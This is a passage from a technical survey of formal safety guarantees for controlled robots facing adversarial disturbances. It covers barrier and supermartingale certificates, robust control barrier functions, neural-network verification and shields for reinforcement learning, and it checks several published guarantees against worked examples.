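The first two conditions on $B$ apply only to parts of the floor. Suppose the start set consists of the states where a polynomial $g_0$ is non-negative. The solver looks for a second sum of squares, the multiplier $\lambda_0$, such that $\delta-B-\lambda_0g_0$ is a sum of squares. This implies $B\le\delta$ wherever $g_0\ge0$. The solver handles the unsafe set in the same way, with its own polynomial and multiplier.

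On the landing with $B=x^2$, the start set is $0.01-x^2\ge0$ and the unsafe set is $x^2-1\ge0$. With both multipliers equal to 1, the two expressions are exactly 0, which counts as a sum of squares. For the growth condition,

$$B(x)+c-\mathbb E_w[B(0.1a+w)]=x^2+0.01\,(1-a^2),$$

which is non-negative for every permitted attack.

For a fixed controller, all the unknown coefficients enter these conditions linearly, so the solver can minimise $\delta+cN$ directly. The amount of computation grows polynomially with the number of variables if the degree stays fixed. Jagtap and colleagues report 18 minutes for a building with ten room temperatures, where a grid with 20 intervals per room would have about ten trillion cells. The method requires polynomial dynamics, and it can miss a valid certificate because some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares.

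Searching for the controller at the same time is harder, because the expected next value multiplies the unknown coefficients of $B$ by those of the unknown policy. Ramasubramanian and colleagues try to avoid these products by keeping the command $u$ as a separate variable. With $s(x)$ as the policy, $g(x)\ge0$ describing the state space and $\lambda$ as a multiplier, they require

$$-\mathbb E_w[B(f(x,u,a,w))]+B(x)-\big(u-s(x)\big)-\lambda(x)\,g(x)+c$$

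to be a sum of squares for every attack. Substituting $u=s(x)$ removes the bracket and leaves the growth condition.

However, this expression can never be a sum of squares as a polynomial in both $x$ and $u$. Since $B$ is non-negative, the first term is at most 0, so the term $-u$ eventually makes the expression negative as $u$ increases. The condition would have to include the limits on $u$. The condition also doesn't keep the policy $s(x)$ within those limits, so the resulting controller might issue commands that the motors cannot carry out. A designer can instead alternate between searching for $B$ with the policy fixed and improving the policy with $B$ fixed, although the result may depend on the first policy tried.

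*Formal Synthesis of Stochastic Systems via Control Barrier Certificates* (Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani, 2019) proposes a second method for machines that have only a finite list of commands. A program finds a $B$ that meets the conditions at a finite set of sample states, looks for a state where $B$ violates them, adds that state to the set and tries again. The paper warns that a certificate may not exist and that, even if one does, no algorithm is guaranteed to find it.

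### From one danger to a temporal-logic task

A single certificate bounds the chance that the system moves from one set of states to another. Jagtap and colleagues handle a temporal-logic formula over $N$ steps by building an automaton for its negation and listing the ways the task can fail.

Suppose the robot must never enter the stairwell, and once its wheels have touched a wet floor it must never enter the archive:

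$$\mathsf G\,\neg\mathit{stairs}\;\wedge\;\mathsf G\big(\mathit{wet}\rightarrow\mathsf G\,\neg\mathit{archive}\big).$$

The automaton for failure starts in *dry*, moves to *soiled* when the robot touches the wet floor, and moves to *failed* when the robot enters the stairwell or enters the archive with soiled wheels. Apart from steps that leave the automaton's state unchanged, only two paths lead to failure. The robot can go straight from its start region to the stairwell, or go to the wet floor and from there to the archive or the stairwell.

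Each leg of a path is a problem for one certificate. Say the certificates give at most 0.01 for reaching the stairwell from the start, 0.2 for reaching the wet floor from the start, and 0.07 for reaching the archive or the stairwell from the wet floor. The probability of failure is then at most

$$0.01+0.2\times0.07=0.024.$$

Multiplying along a path is valid because the last certificate covers every point of the wet floor, so its bound holds wherever the robot enters. In general, the method adds up the products over all paths:

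$$\Pr(\varphi\text{ fails within }N\text{ steps})\;\le\;\sum_{\text{paths}}\;\prod_{\text{legs}}\,(\delta_i+c_iT_i).$$

Here $T_i$ is the time allowed for leg $i$. If the automaton can wait at that point, the method allows each leg almost the whole horizon, even though the legs must share it, which makes the bound somewhat pessimistic. If the program finds no certificate for a leg, it uses the bound 1 for that leg, but the other legs on the path may still make the product small.

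From *dry*, the robot has to avoid both the wet floor and the stairwell. When a controller is involved, separate certificates for these dangers could come with two policies that give different commands. The 2019 paper by Jagtap and colleagues therefore merges the two dangers into one target, with one certificate and one policy. The controller switches to another policy when the automaton changes state.

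Merging can make the bound much looser. If the probability of reaching either danger is at most 0.21, the method uses 0.21 for each, although most of that probability comes from the wet floor, which does no harm by itself. The bound on failure rises from 0.024 to $0.21+0.21\times0.07$, or about 0.22. The designer can undo some of this increase by then holding the policy fixed and computing a separate certificate for each danger, as in the 2018 paper.

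The decomposition works for tasks that fail when some event occurs. It gives no useful bound for "reach the depot within $N$ steps", which fails if the robot doesn't arrive in time. The automaton for the negation of this task accepts from the first step for as long as the robot stays away from the depot, so there is no event for a certificate to bound, and the method returns the trivial bound of 1. The method therefore covers only the stairwell half of the depot-and-stairwell task, and only for a limited time. Certificates for arrival and for endless tasks need different conditions.

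### Checking the published guarantees

Ramasubramanian and colleagues illustrate their method with an agent on a plane that must avoid three obstacles for ten steps. Its position follows

$$x_1(k+1)=-0.5x_1x_2+w_1,\qquad x_2(k+1)=x_1x_2+0.1x_2+u+0.6a+w_2,$$

with the attack $a$ and both noise terms between $-1$ and $1$. The start set is the disc $x_1^2+x_2^2\le0.9$. The preprint reports a guarantee of 0.9922 with $c=0$, which requires $\delta=0.0078$, and prints the certificate

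$$B=0.16-0.144\,x_1+0.1239\,x_2+0.1915\,x_1^2+0.1201\,x_2^2+0.1868\,x_1x_2.$$

This function fails all three conditions. At the origin, which is a start state, it equals 0.16, about 20 times the required maximum, and it reaches 0.47 elsewhere in the start disc. At $(2,-2)$, a corner of one obstacle, it should be at least 1 but is 0.12, lower than at the origin. It also violates the growth condition, which with $c=0$ requires the expected next value from the origin to be at most 0.16. Whatever the controller does, that expected value is at least 0.23 without any attack and at least 0.27 under the worst one.

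The paper acknowledges that $B$ is below 1 in part of an obstacle, and suggests that treating the three obstacles as one union made the estimate conservative. But a conservative certificate would be too high on safe states, which doesn't explain why $B$ is too low on unsafe ones. The union may still be the cause, because the method describes each set by a list of inequalities that must all hold. If one list combines the inequalities for three separate obstacles, it describes only points that lie in all three at once. No such points exist, so the condition on unsafe states doesn't constrain $B$, and each obstacle needs its own condition.

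A misprinted coefficient cannot explain the figure, because no degree-two polynomial could justify it on these regions. The noise already rules out $c=0$, as it did on the landing. The degree also limits how fast $B$ can rise. If a non-negative degree-two polynomial is at most $\delta$ on a line segment of half-length $r$, it is at most $\delta(d/r)^2$ at a distance $d$ from the midpoint, for $d \ge r$. The start disc has $r^2=0.9$, and the nearest obstacle begins at $d=2$, where $B$ must be at least 1. So $\delta$ is at least $0.9/4=0.225$, and the guarantee is at most 0.775.

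The same kind of limit applies to two of the three case studies in the 2018 paper by Jagtap and colleagues. In the building study, all ten rooms start between 18 and 19.75 degrees and must not all end up between 20.25 and 22. Along the line where every room has the same temperature, $r=0.875$ and $d=1.375$. The other study uses a certificate of degree four for a model of a convection loop. The limit for that degree comes from Chebyshev polynomials, which grow faster outside an interval than any other polynomial of the same degree with the same bounds inside it. In this study, $B$ can rise by a factor of at most 49 between the start set and the unsafe set.

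| Example | Degree of $B$ | Reported guarantee | Highest possible with that degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent under attack | 2 | 0.9922 | 0.775 |
| Ten-room building | 2 | 0.9820 | 0.595 |
| Convection loop | 4 | 0.9859 | 0.980 |

The building result has a second problem, since the paper states a horizon of 50 steps but allows only 9 in the calculation.

The remaining case study reports a success probability of at least 0.99411 over five steps, but the region where runs start shares a border with the region they must avoid. On that border, $B$ would have to be both at most $\delta$ and at least 1, so the certificate can only show that the chance of failure is at most 1. The reported guarantee is also false for some starting points. From $(-0.01,\,1)$, just inside the start region, the noise carries the state across the border at the first step with probability 0.42. The 2019 paper by Jagtap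 and colleagues uses regions with gaps between them.

Simulations of 10,000 to 50,000 runs gave success rates above the reported guarantee in all three 2018 studies. The guaranteed rates may therefore be realistic for typical starting points, but a certificate is supposed to cover even the worst starting point.

Numerical error may have contributed. Semidefinite solvers work with rounded numbers and accept small violations, so they can report a certificate where none exists. *Correct-By-Construction Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (Panja and Platzer, 2025) converts the entries of the solver's matrix $Q$ to exact fractions and then rechecks that $Q$ has no negative eigenvalues. But the errors in the printed certificate for the agent under attack are too large for rounding alone to explain, and they can be found by evaluating $B$ at the origin and at one corner of an obstacle.

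None of this affects the bound $\delta+cN$, which holds for any $B$ that meets the conditions. The agent may be able to avoid the obstacles with probability 0.9922. To prove this on these regions, the designer would need a positive $c$ and a polynomial of at least degree six. A degree-six polynomial in two variables has 28 coefficients, compared with six for a quadratic, so the search would still be small.

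## Can certificates cover endless tasks, and can they be learned?

For a robot that has to work forever, the bound $\delta+cN$ eventually reaches 1 and gives no guarantee. Even with the degree-eight certificate on the landing, it reaches 1 after about 3.6 million steps, or 41 days at one step per second.

A certificate with $c=0$ avoids this, but Anand, Lavaei and Zamani (2021) acknowledge in *Compositional Synthesis of Control Barrier Certificates for Networks of Stochastic Systems* that this condition can be quite restrictive and such a certificate may not exist.

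Even then, the certificate covers only the stairwell half of the task. To prove that the robot visits the depot infinitely often, the designer must also show that it keeps making progress. Several kinds of certificate can show this, and programs can learn some certificates from sampled states. A learned certificate is a proof only after a program has checked it over the whole region it covers.

### A function that has to keep falling

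In the corridor example, the depot is at cell 0, the stairwell is at cell 5, and each of the jammer's attempts to block a command fails with probability 0.2. In cells 1 to 4, the robot heads for the depot, and after each visit it steps out to cell 1. Let $V$ be the robot's distance from the depot in cells. When the robot is away from the depot, $V$ falls by at least 0.2 per step on average, whatever the jammer does. When the robot is at the depot, $V$ rises by at most 1 in the next step.

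If the visits ever stopped, $V$ would keep falling by 0.2 per step on average, which is impossible for a function that is never negative. The robot therefore visits the depot infinitely often with probability 1. From cell 4, it reaches the depot in at most $4/0.2=20$ steps on average.

Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, extend this idea to all omega-regular tasks. They use a deterministic Streett automaton, which has a list of pairs of state sets $(A,B)$. It accepts a run if, for every pair, the run visits $A$ only finitely often or $B$ infinitely often. For each pair, the designer needs a non-negative function $V$ and positive constants $\varepsilon$ and $M$ such that

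$$\mathbb E[V(\text{next state})]\;\le\;\begin{cases}V(x)-\varepsilon & \text{if } x \text{ is in } A \text{ but not in } B,\\ V(x)+M & \text{if } x \text{ is in } B,\\ V(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Such a function is a Streett supermartingale. The depot task needs only one pair, with every state in $A$ and the *just visited* states in $B$. The designer must also find an invariant, a set the run never leaves, that excludes *trapped*, where $V$ would have to fall forever.

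In one of their examples, $x$ starts at 100 and follows $x(t+1)=\kappa x(t)+w(t)$, with $w$ uniform between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. $x$ must eventually settle between $-1$ and $1$ without first dropping below $-1$. With $\kappa=0.5$, they use $V=x+1$ until the automaton registers that $x$ is below 1, and $V=0$ afterwards. Until then, $V$ falls by at least 0.5 per step on average. Their algorithm fixes the general forms of $V$, the invariant and the controller, then uses a solver to search for all their coefficients at once.

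Their model allows only random noise from a fixed distribution. But the theorem behind it holds for any random process, so the guarantee also covers an adversary if the condition on $V$ holds for every attack. It does in this example, because $V$ still falls by at least 0.4 per step when an adversary chooses $w$ freely between $-0.1$ and $0.1$.

### When success is not certain

If the only road to the depot carries a 10 per cent risk of ending up in the stairwell, nothing can prove that the task succeeds with probability 1. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) handles such cases with a region $I$ and another non-negative function, $V_0$. Inside $I$, $V_0$ must not rise on average, and outside $I$ it must be at least 1. The probability of ever leaving $I$ is then at most the starting value of $V_0$, as with a barrier certificate that has $c=0$. The Streett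 conditions only have to hold inside $I$, and they prove that a run that stays in $I$ succeeds with probability 1. The task therefore succeeds with probability at least $1-V_0(\text{start})$.

Their example is a counter that starts at 10 and must reach 0. At each step, it rises by 1 with probability 0.51 and falls by 1 with probability 0.49. The true probability of success is 0.6703. The region contains the numbers from 0 to $y-1$, and $V_0$ is the probability of reaching $y$ before 0. The progress function $V_1=y-x$, where $x$ is the counter's value, falls by 0.02 per step on average until the counter reaches 0.

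A drift away from the target can prove progress because it shows that the counter can't stay between 0 and $y$ forever. If the counter never reaches $y$, it must reach 0. The guarantee is 0.62 with $y=50$, 0.66 with $y=100$ and 0.6702 with $y=200$.

This paper also assumes random noise, and an adversary can invalidate the proof in this example. Suppose the adversary can set the probability of a rise anywhere between 0.49 and 0.51 at each step. If it chooses 0.49, $V_1$ rises by 0.02 on average instead of falling. The guarantee of 0.62 still holds, because the counter eventually leaves every bounded range and $V_0$ doesn't rise on average, but the designer has to find a different progress function to prove it.

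Abate and colleagues show that, for the random systems they study, a suitable region exists for any desired accuracy. However, they note that their practical search for the functions may end with a trivial bound.

### Certificates over pairs of states

Murali, Trivedi and Zamani (2024), in *Closure Certificates*, use a function $T(x,y)$ of two states, which must be non-negative whenever the system can get from $x$ to $y$. To prove that the system visits a region only finitely often, $T$ must be bounded and meet three conditions for some $\xi>0$:

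- $T(x,x')\ge0$ for every possible next state $x'$ of $x$.
- If $T(x',y)\ge0$, then $T(x,y)\ge0$.
- If $y$ and $z$ are in the region, $x_0$ is a start state, and both $T(x_0,y)$ and $T(y,z)$ are non-negative, then $T(x_0,z)\le T(x_0,y)-\xi$.

By the last condition, $T(x_0,\cdot)$ falls by at least $\xi$ from each visit to the next. It is bounded above and must stay non-negative, so only finitely many visits can occur.

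Suppose the robot moves one cell per step towards the depot at cell 0 and then stays there. Let $T(x,y)=y$ if $y<x$ or $y=0$, and $-1$ otherwise. This function meets all three conditions with $\xi=1$, so the robot spends only finitely many steps outside the depot. If it starts at cell 4, the values of $T$ on the way are 3, 2 and 1.

For an LTL task, Murali and colleagues combine the system with an automaton for the negated formula and prove that every run visits the accepting states only finitely often. They assume the system already includes its controller. The first two conditions cover every possible next state, so the proof holds even if an adversary chooses the next state.

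However, closure certificates do not account for probability. The jammer that fails to block 20 per cent of commands could still block all of them. That run has probability 0, but a certificate has to cover it, so no certificate exists for the jammed corridor. The bound on $T$ also limits the number of visits to at most $1+T_{\max}/\xi$, where $T_{\max}$ is the largest value of $T$. With the usual automaton for the negation of $\mathsf{GF}\,\mathit{depot}$, the certificate therefore proves a fixed limit on every wait between depot visits, which is more than the task requires.

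For safety, the third condition becomes $T(x_0,x_u)\le-\xi$ for every start state $x_0$ and unsafe state $x_u$. Murali and colleagues show that for any degree $d$, some safe system has a linear closure certificate but no polynomial barrier certificate of degree $d$. But $T$ has twice as many variables as a barrier certificate. With six state variables, a degree-four polynomial barrier certificate has 210 coefficients, while a closure certificate of the same degree has 1,820.

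### Staying safe under every bounded disturbance

If the disturbance has a known limit, the designer can guarantee the safety half of the task forever and with certainty. A robust discrete-time control barrier function $h$ is non-negative on a set $C$ of safe states. For every $x$ in $C$, there must be one permitted command $u$ such that

$$h\big(f(x,u)+w\big)\;\ge\;h(x)-\gamma\big(h(x)\big)\quad\text{for every disturbance } w \text{ in the bounded set } W.$$

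Here $f(x,u)$ is the next state without a disturbance, and $\gamma$ is an increasing function with $\gamma(0)=0$ and $\gamma(r)\le r$. The right-hand side is therefore never negative, so the next state and all later states are also in $C$. With $\gamma(r)=0.1r$, the robot can lose at most a tenth of its remaining margin per step. The same command must work for every disturbance, so the guarantee holds even if the adversary sees the command before choosing the disturbance.

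A program can't check infinitely many disturbances one by one. Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels (2025), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, replace them with a safety margin:

$$h\big(f(x,u)\big)\;\ge\;h(x)-\gamma\big(h(x)\big)+L\,w_{\max},$$

where $L$ is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how steeply $h$ can change within $C$, and $w_{\max}$ is the size of the largest disturbance.

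On the landing, attack and noise together move the robot by at most 0.2 metres per step. Let $h=0.81-x^2$, so $C$ contains the positions within 0.9 metres of the middle, and $L=1.8$. Without a disturbance, the command $u=-0.5x$ would bring the robot to the middle, where $h=0.81$. With $\gamma(r)=r$, the condition becomes $0.81\ge1.8\times0.2=0.36$, which holds. The robot is therefore safe forever, whereas the guarantee from $B=x^2$ covered only 74 steps.

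The margin is pessimistic in the middle, where the disturbance can lower $h$ by only 0.04, not 0.36. The guarantee also depends on the limit on the disturbance's size. Gaussian noise has no largest value, so the robot would eventually fall.

### Learning from counterexamples

Shakhesi and colleagues learn $h$ from sampled states. Their program trains a polynomial $h$, the constant in $\gamma$ and a neural-network controller until all samples meet the conditions. This $h$ is only a candidate, because it may violate the conditions between samples. As in the 2019 method of Jagtap and colleagues, a second program then searches for violating states and adds them to the samples for retraining. It searches only over states because the margin $L\,w_{\max}$ already covers the disturbances.

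To check a candidate function, the program divides the region into boxes. It finds the best command for the middle of each box and calculates a lower bound on how well that command does anywhere in the box. If the bound is high enough, the box passes. Otherwise, the program splits it. When a box is too small to split, the program treats its middle as a counterexample. The program may therefore reject a valid function, but it never accepts an invalid one. The check doesn't use the neural controller, so a badly trained controller can't invalidate the result.

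On a laptop, the method took about eight minutes for a system with two state variables and disturbances of size up to 0.04. The resulting $C$ is an ellipse that covers about 35 per cent of the safe disc.

The second test, a cart with a pole, took about 12 minutes, and its published model has no disturbance. The model has four state variables, but the safety rule limits only the pole's angle and angular speed, so the cart could roll off the end of its track without violating the rule. The learned $h$ also uses only the angle and angular speed, so the test gives little evidence of how well the method works with four variables. Shakhesi and colleagues note that verification time grows exponentially with the number of states.

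### Verifying a neural network

A neural network can represent more complicated safe sets than a low-degree polynomial, but it is harder to verify. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) encloses the network between linear functions in each small region. The method places one straight line above and one below each unit's activation function, then combines these lines layer by layer into bounds on the whole network. Because the machine moves in continuous time, the barrier condition depends on how fast $h$ changes, so the method must also bound the network's gradient.

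Suppose the program has to prove that $0.3+\max(0,x)-x/2$ is non-negative for $x$ between $-1$ and $1$. If it replaces $\max(0,x)$ with its lower bound 0, the lower bound on the expression is $-0.2$, which is too low for the proof. It then splits the interval at 0. On the left half $\max(0,x)$ is exactly 0, and on the right half it is exactly $x$, so the expression is at least 0.3 on both halves.

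Vertovec and colleagues verified all six of their test networks completely. For comparison, they ran dReal, a solver that works with the exact nonlinear formulas, on the same networks.

| Units per layer | Regions examined | Bound propagation | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 seconds | 635 seconds |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 seconds | 1,820 seconds |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 seconds | timed out |
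| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 seconds | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 seconds | not available |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 seconds | not available |

Networks of the same size can take very different amounts of time. One with two layers of 64 units took under two seconds, while another took 36 minutes because the program had to examine about 2,000 times as many regions.

The models in these tests have no disturbance, so the verified functions guarantee nothing against an adversary. The method could probably handle bounded disturbances, since its bounds on the gradient also limit how much they can change $h$.

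### Passing tests without a proof

Without verification, a certificate can pass many tests and still be wrong. One that is wrong on 0.01 per cent of its set passes 10,000 random tests with probability 0.37. The guarantee depends on every step leading back into $C$, so it fails for every starting point from which the robot can reach even one bad state, and an adversary can deliberately push the robot into that state.

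Checking the condition at samples can prove that it holds everywhere, if the samples are close enough together. If the condition holds at every sample with a margin of 0.05, and its value changes by at most 5 per metre, then it also holds within one centimetre of each sample. Covering a floor of 10 by 10 metres takes about 500,000 samples. Adding heading and speed, scaled to the same range, raises this to about a trillion. Shakhesi and colleagues call this approach elegant but computationally demanding, and prefer to search for counterexamples.

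### Checking and estimating while the robot runs

The controller can check the condition at each state it reaches, instead of relying on a certificate verified in advance. This takes much less computation, but it may reveal a problem too late. Suppose the robot is six metres from the stairwell and moving at four metres per step. Before each move, it can reduce its speed by one metre per step. A learned $h$ measures only the distance to the stairwell. The robot brakes and moves three metres, then two, and $h$ is still positive after each move. It is now one metre away, and even with full braking its next move is one metre, which takes it into the stairwell. Verification would have found this failure before the robot set out. A run-time check is therefore safe only if the robot always has a fallback, such as stopping immediately.

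The controller can also estimate the disturbance as it runs. A fixed bound $w_{\max}$ must cover the worst case, and if it is too large, a certificate may not exist. An adaptive certificate replaces this bound with an estimate based on the difference between each measured state and the state the controller predicted.

The guarantee from such an estimate depends on how the disturbance behaves. Suppose a sloping floor pushes the robot by an unknown constant between $-0.1$ and $0.1$ metres per step, and noise adds at most 0.02 metres in either direction. One measurement narrows the constant to an interval no wider than 0.04 metres, and later measurements can narrow it further. The true value always lies within the interval, so the safety guarantee remains certain.

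If the disturbances are random instead, the controller might use the largest one so far as its limit. If they are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the next one exceeds the largest of $n$ earlier ones with probability $1/(n+1)$, which is 1 per cent after 99 steps. But even if the controller updates its limit after every step, on average about nine disturbances between step 100 and step 1,000,000 will be larger than the certificate assumed. For an endless guarantee, the designer needs either a known upper limit on the disturbances or a safety allowance that makes the risk per step shrink fast enough for the total risk to stay small.

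An adversary doesn't have to follow either pattern. It can push gently while the controller builds its estimate, wait until the robot relies on that estimate to pass close to the stairwell, and then push as hard as it can. The controller therefore has to keep enough distance to withstand the largest sudden increase the adversary could produce, and it can't determine the size of that increase from past measurements.

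## Can an agent be kept safe while it is still learning?

Minimax Q-learning converges only if the robot tries every action in every state, including the actions that send it into the stairwell. A shield can block those actions from the first step of training if the designer already knows what the adversary can do. If the designer has to estimate this from data, someone must first collect the data without the shield.

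### Solving the safety game

In 2015, Bloem and colleagues proposed shields, components that correct a running system's output. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted the idea to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). They compute the shield from a safety game, which the controller wins by staying in safe states forever. The adversary is the environment, which can respond to each action in any way the designer's model permits.

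Let $W_0$ be the set of all safe states. Each round of the computation keeps only the states from which the controller can stay in the current set for one more step:

$$W_{i+1}=\{s\in W_i : \text{some command leads back into } W_i \text{ whatever the adversary does}\}.$$

The computation stops when a round removes no states, so it needs at most one more round than there are states. The remaining set $W$ is the winning region. In each state of $W$, the shield allows exactly the commands that keep the robot in $W$ under every attack.

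Suppose the corridor has the depot at cell 0, with a wall behind it, and the stairwell at cell 5. The robot can command a move of $-1$, $0$ or $+1$, and the adversary can push it one cell, or two on the polished floor of cells 3 and 4.

| Cell | Largest push | Round 1 | Round 2 | Commands the shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (depot) | 1 | stays | stays | $-1$, $0$, $+1$ |
| 1 | 1 | stays | stays | $-1$, $0$ |
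| 2 | 1 | stays | stays | $-1$ |
| 3 | 2 | stays | removed | none |
| 4 | 2 | removed | removed | none |

From cell 4, even the command $-1$ can end in the stairwell. From cell 3, the robot survives the next step but may land in cell 4, so the second round also removes cell 3. A rule that checked only one step ahead would let the robot enter cell 3. If the adversary could push the robot by two cells everywhere, the computation would remove every cell, and no shield would exist.

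Choosing at random helped the robot at the two doors, but it can't help here because every command the robot might draw has to be safe against every attack. The guarantee therefore holds even if the adversary sees the command first.

A shield may need memory. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a 100-litre water tank whose valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Up to two litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and there may be no outflow. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, several seconds before the tank could overflow. It must also keep track of how long ago the valve last moved.

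The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or replace an unsafe action afterwards. Both versions interfere as little as possible, because they block an action only if the environment, as modelled, could respond in a way that leads to a violation. The tests covered two grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the game Seaquest. Computing the shield took at most about two seconds in the tests for which the paper reports a time. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

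### When some risk is unavoidable

The safety game treats every outcome with positive probability as a move the adversary might make. If every step near the stairwell has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a fall, the shield blocks every such step. A probabilistic shield allows steps with a small risk, but limiting the total risk is harder than it looks.

Jansen and colleagues (2020) block an action if its risk exceeds the lowest risk available in the same state by more than a chosen factor. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that checking each action separately in this way doesn't limit the risk of the whole run. Suppose the robot can take two shortcuts in a row and must then cross a wet patch. Each of the three carries a 0.1 risk of a fall, and the limit for the run is 0.2. Taking either shortcut and then acting as safely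 as possible gives a risk of 0.19. A shield that checks each action against the limit therefore allows both shortcuts, although taking both raises the risk to 0.271.

Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can enforce a risk limit strictly between 0 and 1 on every agent without interfering with some safe agents. Suppose a lift takes the robot to floor 1 or floor 2 with equal probability. Each floor has a safe detour and a shortcut with a 0.2 risk of a fall, and the limit is 0.1. An agent that takes the shortcut on only one floor has a total risk of 0.1 and is safe, but an agent that takes it on both has a risk of 0.2. When the robot arrives on floor 1 and proposes the shortcut, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done on floor 2. Blocking the shortcut may interfere with a safe agent, but allowing it on both floors would let an unsafe agent exceed the limit.

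A shield fixed in advance can still allow the shortcut on floor 1 but not on floor 2. Heck and colleagues build such shields from the choices that agents propose. They add a choice only if the worst agent the shield would then allow still respects the limit. Their online version blocks a new choice the first time it occurs and may allow it in later runs. Updating the shield in the middle of a run would be unsafe, because the robot could then get permission for the shortcut on whichever floor it reached.

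They test the shields on several simulated tasks. The table shows a drone-delivery task with a limit of 0.2, where the agent ignores safety.

| Shield | Probability of a violation | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Classical shield | 0 | 21% |
| Separate check of each action | 0.240 | 100% |
| Online shield | 0.160 | 54% |
| Shield built from earlier runs | 0.200 | 66% |

The separate check has no effect in this example, since the risk is also 0.240 without a shield. All these shields require the designer to know the transition probabilities, and the model contains no adversary.

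### A shield for uncertain probabilities

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for exact transition probabilities. Its shield works on a robust MDP and keeps the probability of violating an LTL safety formula at or below a limit $p$, even under the worst transition probabilities in the given sets. The shield covers the stairwell half of the running example but not the depot half.

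The designer combines the robust MDP with an automaton that detects violations. Robust value iteration then computes, for each combined state $s$, an upper bound $\beta(s)$ on the risk of a violation if the agent acts as safely as possible from there and the transition probabilities are as bad as the robust MDP allows. $\beta$ is 1 in any state where a violation has already occurred.

While the robot runs, the shield tracks a risk budget $y$, which starts at $p$. With each action $a$, the agent also assigns a budget $v(s')$ to every possible next state, which must be at least $\beta(s')$. It may choose the pair $(a,v)$ at random. The shield accepts the choice if

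$$\mathbb E_{(a,v)}\Big[\sup_{\mu\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\mathbb E_{s'\sim\mu}\big[v(s')\big]\Big]\le y,$$

where $\mathcal P(s,a)$ is the set of possible distributions over next states. The expected budget therefore never rises, even in the worst case, and it equals 1 after a violation. As in the proof for a barrier certificate with $c=0$, the probability of a violation is at most the starting value, here $p$.

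At the lift, the robot has a budget of 0.1. It can assign 0.2 to floor 1 and nothing to floor 2, and then take the shortcut only on floor 1. Because the robot must divide its budget before the lift moves, the shield has the information that was missing in the impossibility proof. If the probability of reaching floor 1 is known only to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the robot can assign at most one sixth to that floor. It can then take the shortcut there with probability 5/6, since $0.6\times 5/6\times 0.2=0.1$.

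Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield accepts stays within the limit (soundness) and that the agent always has at least one acceptable choice. They also claim in the abstract that the shield accepts every safe policy (optimality), but their theorem guarantees only that, for every safe policy, some accepted policy has an expected return almost as high. This guarantee requires the starting risk $\beta$ to be below $p$ and the simplified model used for the shield to meet a technical condition.

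The possible loss is zero if $\beta$ is exact, but it can be large if $\beta is inexact and the starting risk is close to the limit. For example, if $\beta$ is off by at most 0.001 and the starting risk is 0.01 below the limit, the theorem allows a loss of up to 18 per cent of the bound on the total return.

The worst-case probabilities can depend on the whole history and on the chosen action. The guarantee therefore holds against an attacker that adapts and sees each of the agent's actions, as long as the sets $\mathcal P(s,a)$ include all the transition probabilities the attacker can cause.

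### Loosening the shield with data

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the designer can estimate them from samples and put an interval around each estimate. Suppose a shortcut led to a fall in 3 per cent of trials, and the limit is 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 99 per cent interval that extends

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.01)}{2n}}$$

on either side of the observed rate after $n$ trials. After 1,000 trials, the upper end is about 0.08, so the shield blocks the shortcut. After 10,000 trials, it is about 0.046, and the shield allows the shortcut.

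Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are tighter when failures are rare. With 30 falls in 1,000 trials, the upper end is about 0.047, so the shield could already allow the shortcut. But all the intervals in the model have to be correct at once. To be 95 per cent confident of that with 10,000 unknown transitions, each interval can have only a five-in-a-million chance of being wrong. This raises the upper end to about 0.06, and the shield blocks the shortcut again.

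The experiments test the shields on two versions each of a streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often broke the safety limit with small and moderate samples. The robust shields stayed within the limit but earned lower rewards, which approached those of a shield built from the exact probabilities as the number of samples grew. With too little data, the intervals for the probabilities were sometimes so wide that no robust shield existed.

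Each evaluation had only 15 episodes. An agent that fails 5 per cent of the time would pass all 15 with probability 0.46, so the proof is stronger evidence for the robust shield than these tests are.

The samples came from a simulator. If the robot collected 10,000 trials of the shortcut on the real floor, it would fall about 300 times. A shield could protect it during these trials only by blocking the shortcut, and then there would be no new data to narrow the interval. The designer can use records of earlier runs, or close a gate across the stairwell during the trials and count how often the robot hits it. Otherwise the robot has to start with a cautious model based on prior knowledge and stay where that model is sufficient to ensure safety.

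The intervals are valid only if the probabilities are fixed, so an attacker can again mislead the designer by holding back while the samples are gathered. The designer has to widen the intervals by hand to include possible attacks. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues leave extending their method to stochastic games for future work.

### Training against a patrol

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software that computes shields for turn-based stochastic games and connects them to standard learning programs. In one of its grid worlds, an agent must reach a goal without being caught by an adversary. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal, loses 1 if caught and loses 0.01 per step. The shield allows only actions with no risk of capture, however the adversary moves.

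On average over five training runs, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid it reliably, and the number of captures kept rising. The adversary in this test follows a fixed patrol route, so only the worst-case calculation indicates how the shield would perform against a determined pursuer. The comparison also favours the shielded agent because the shield contains a complete model of the game, which the unshielded agent lacked.

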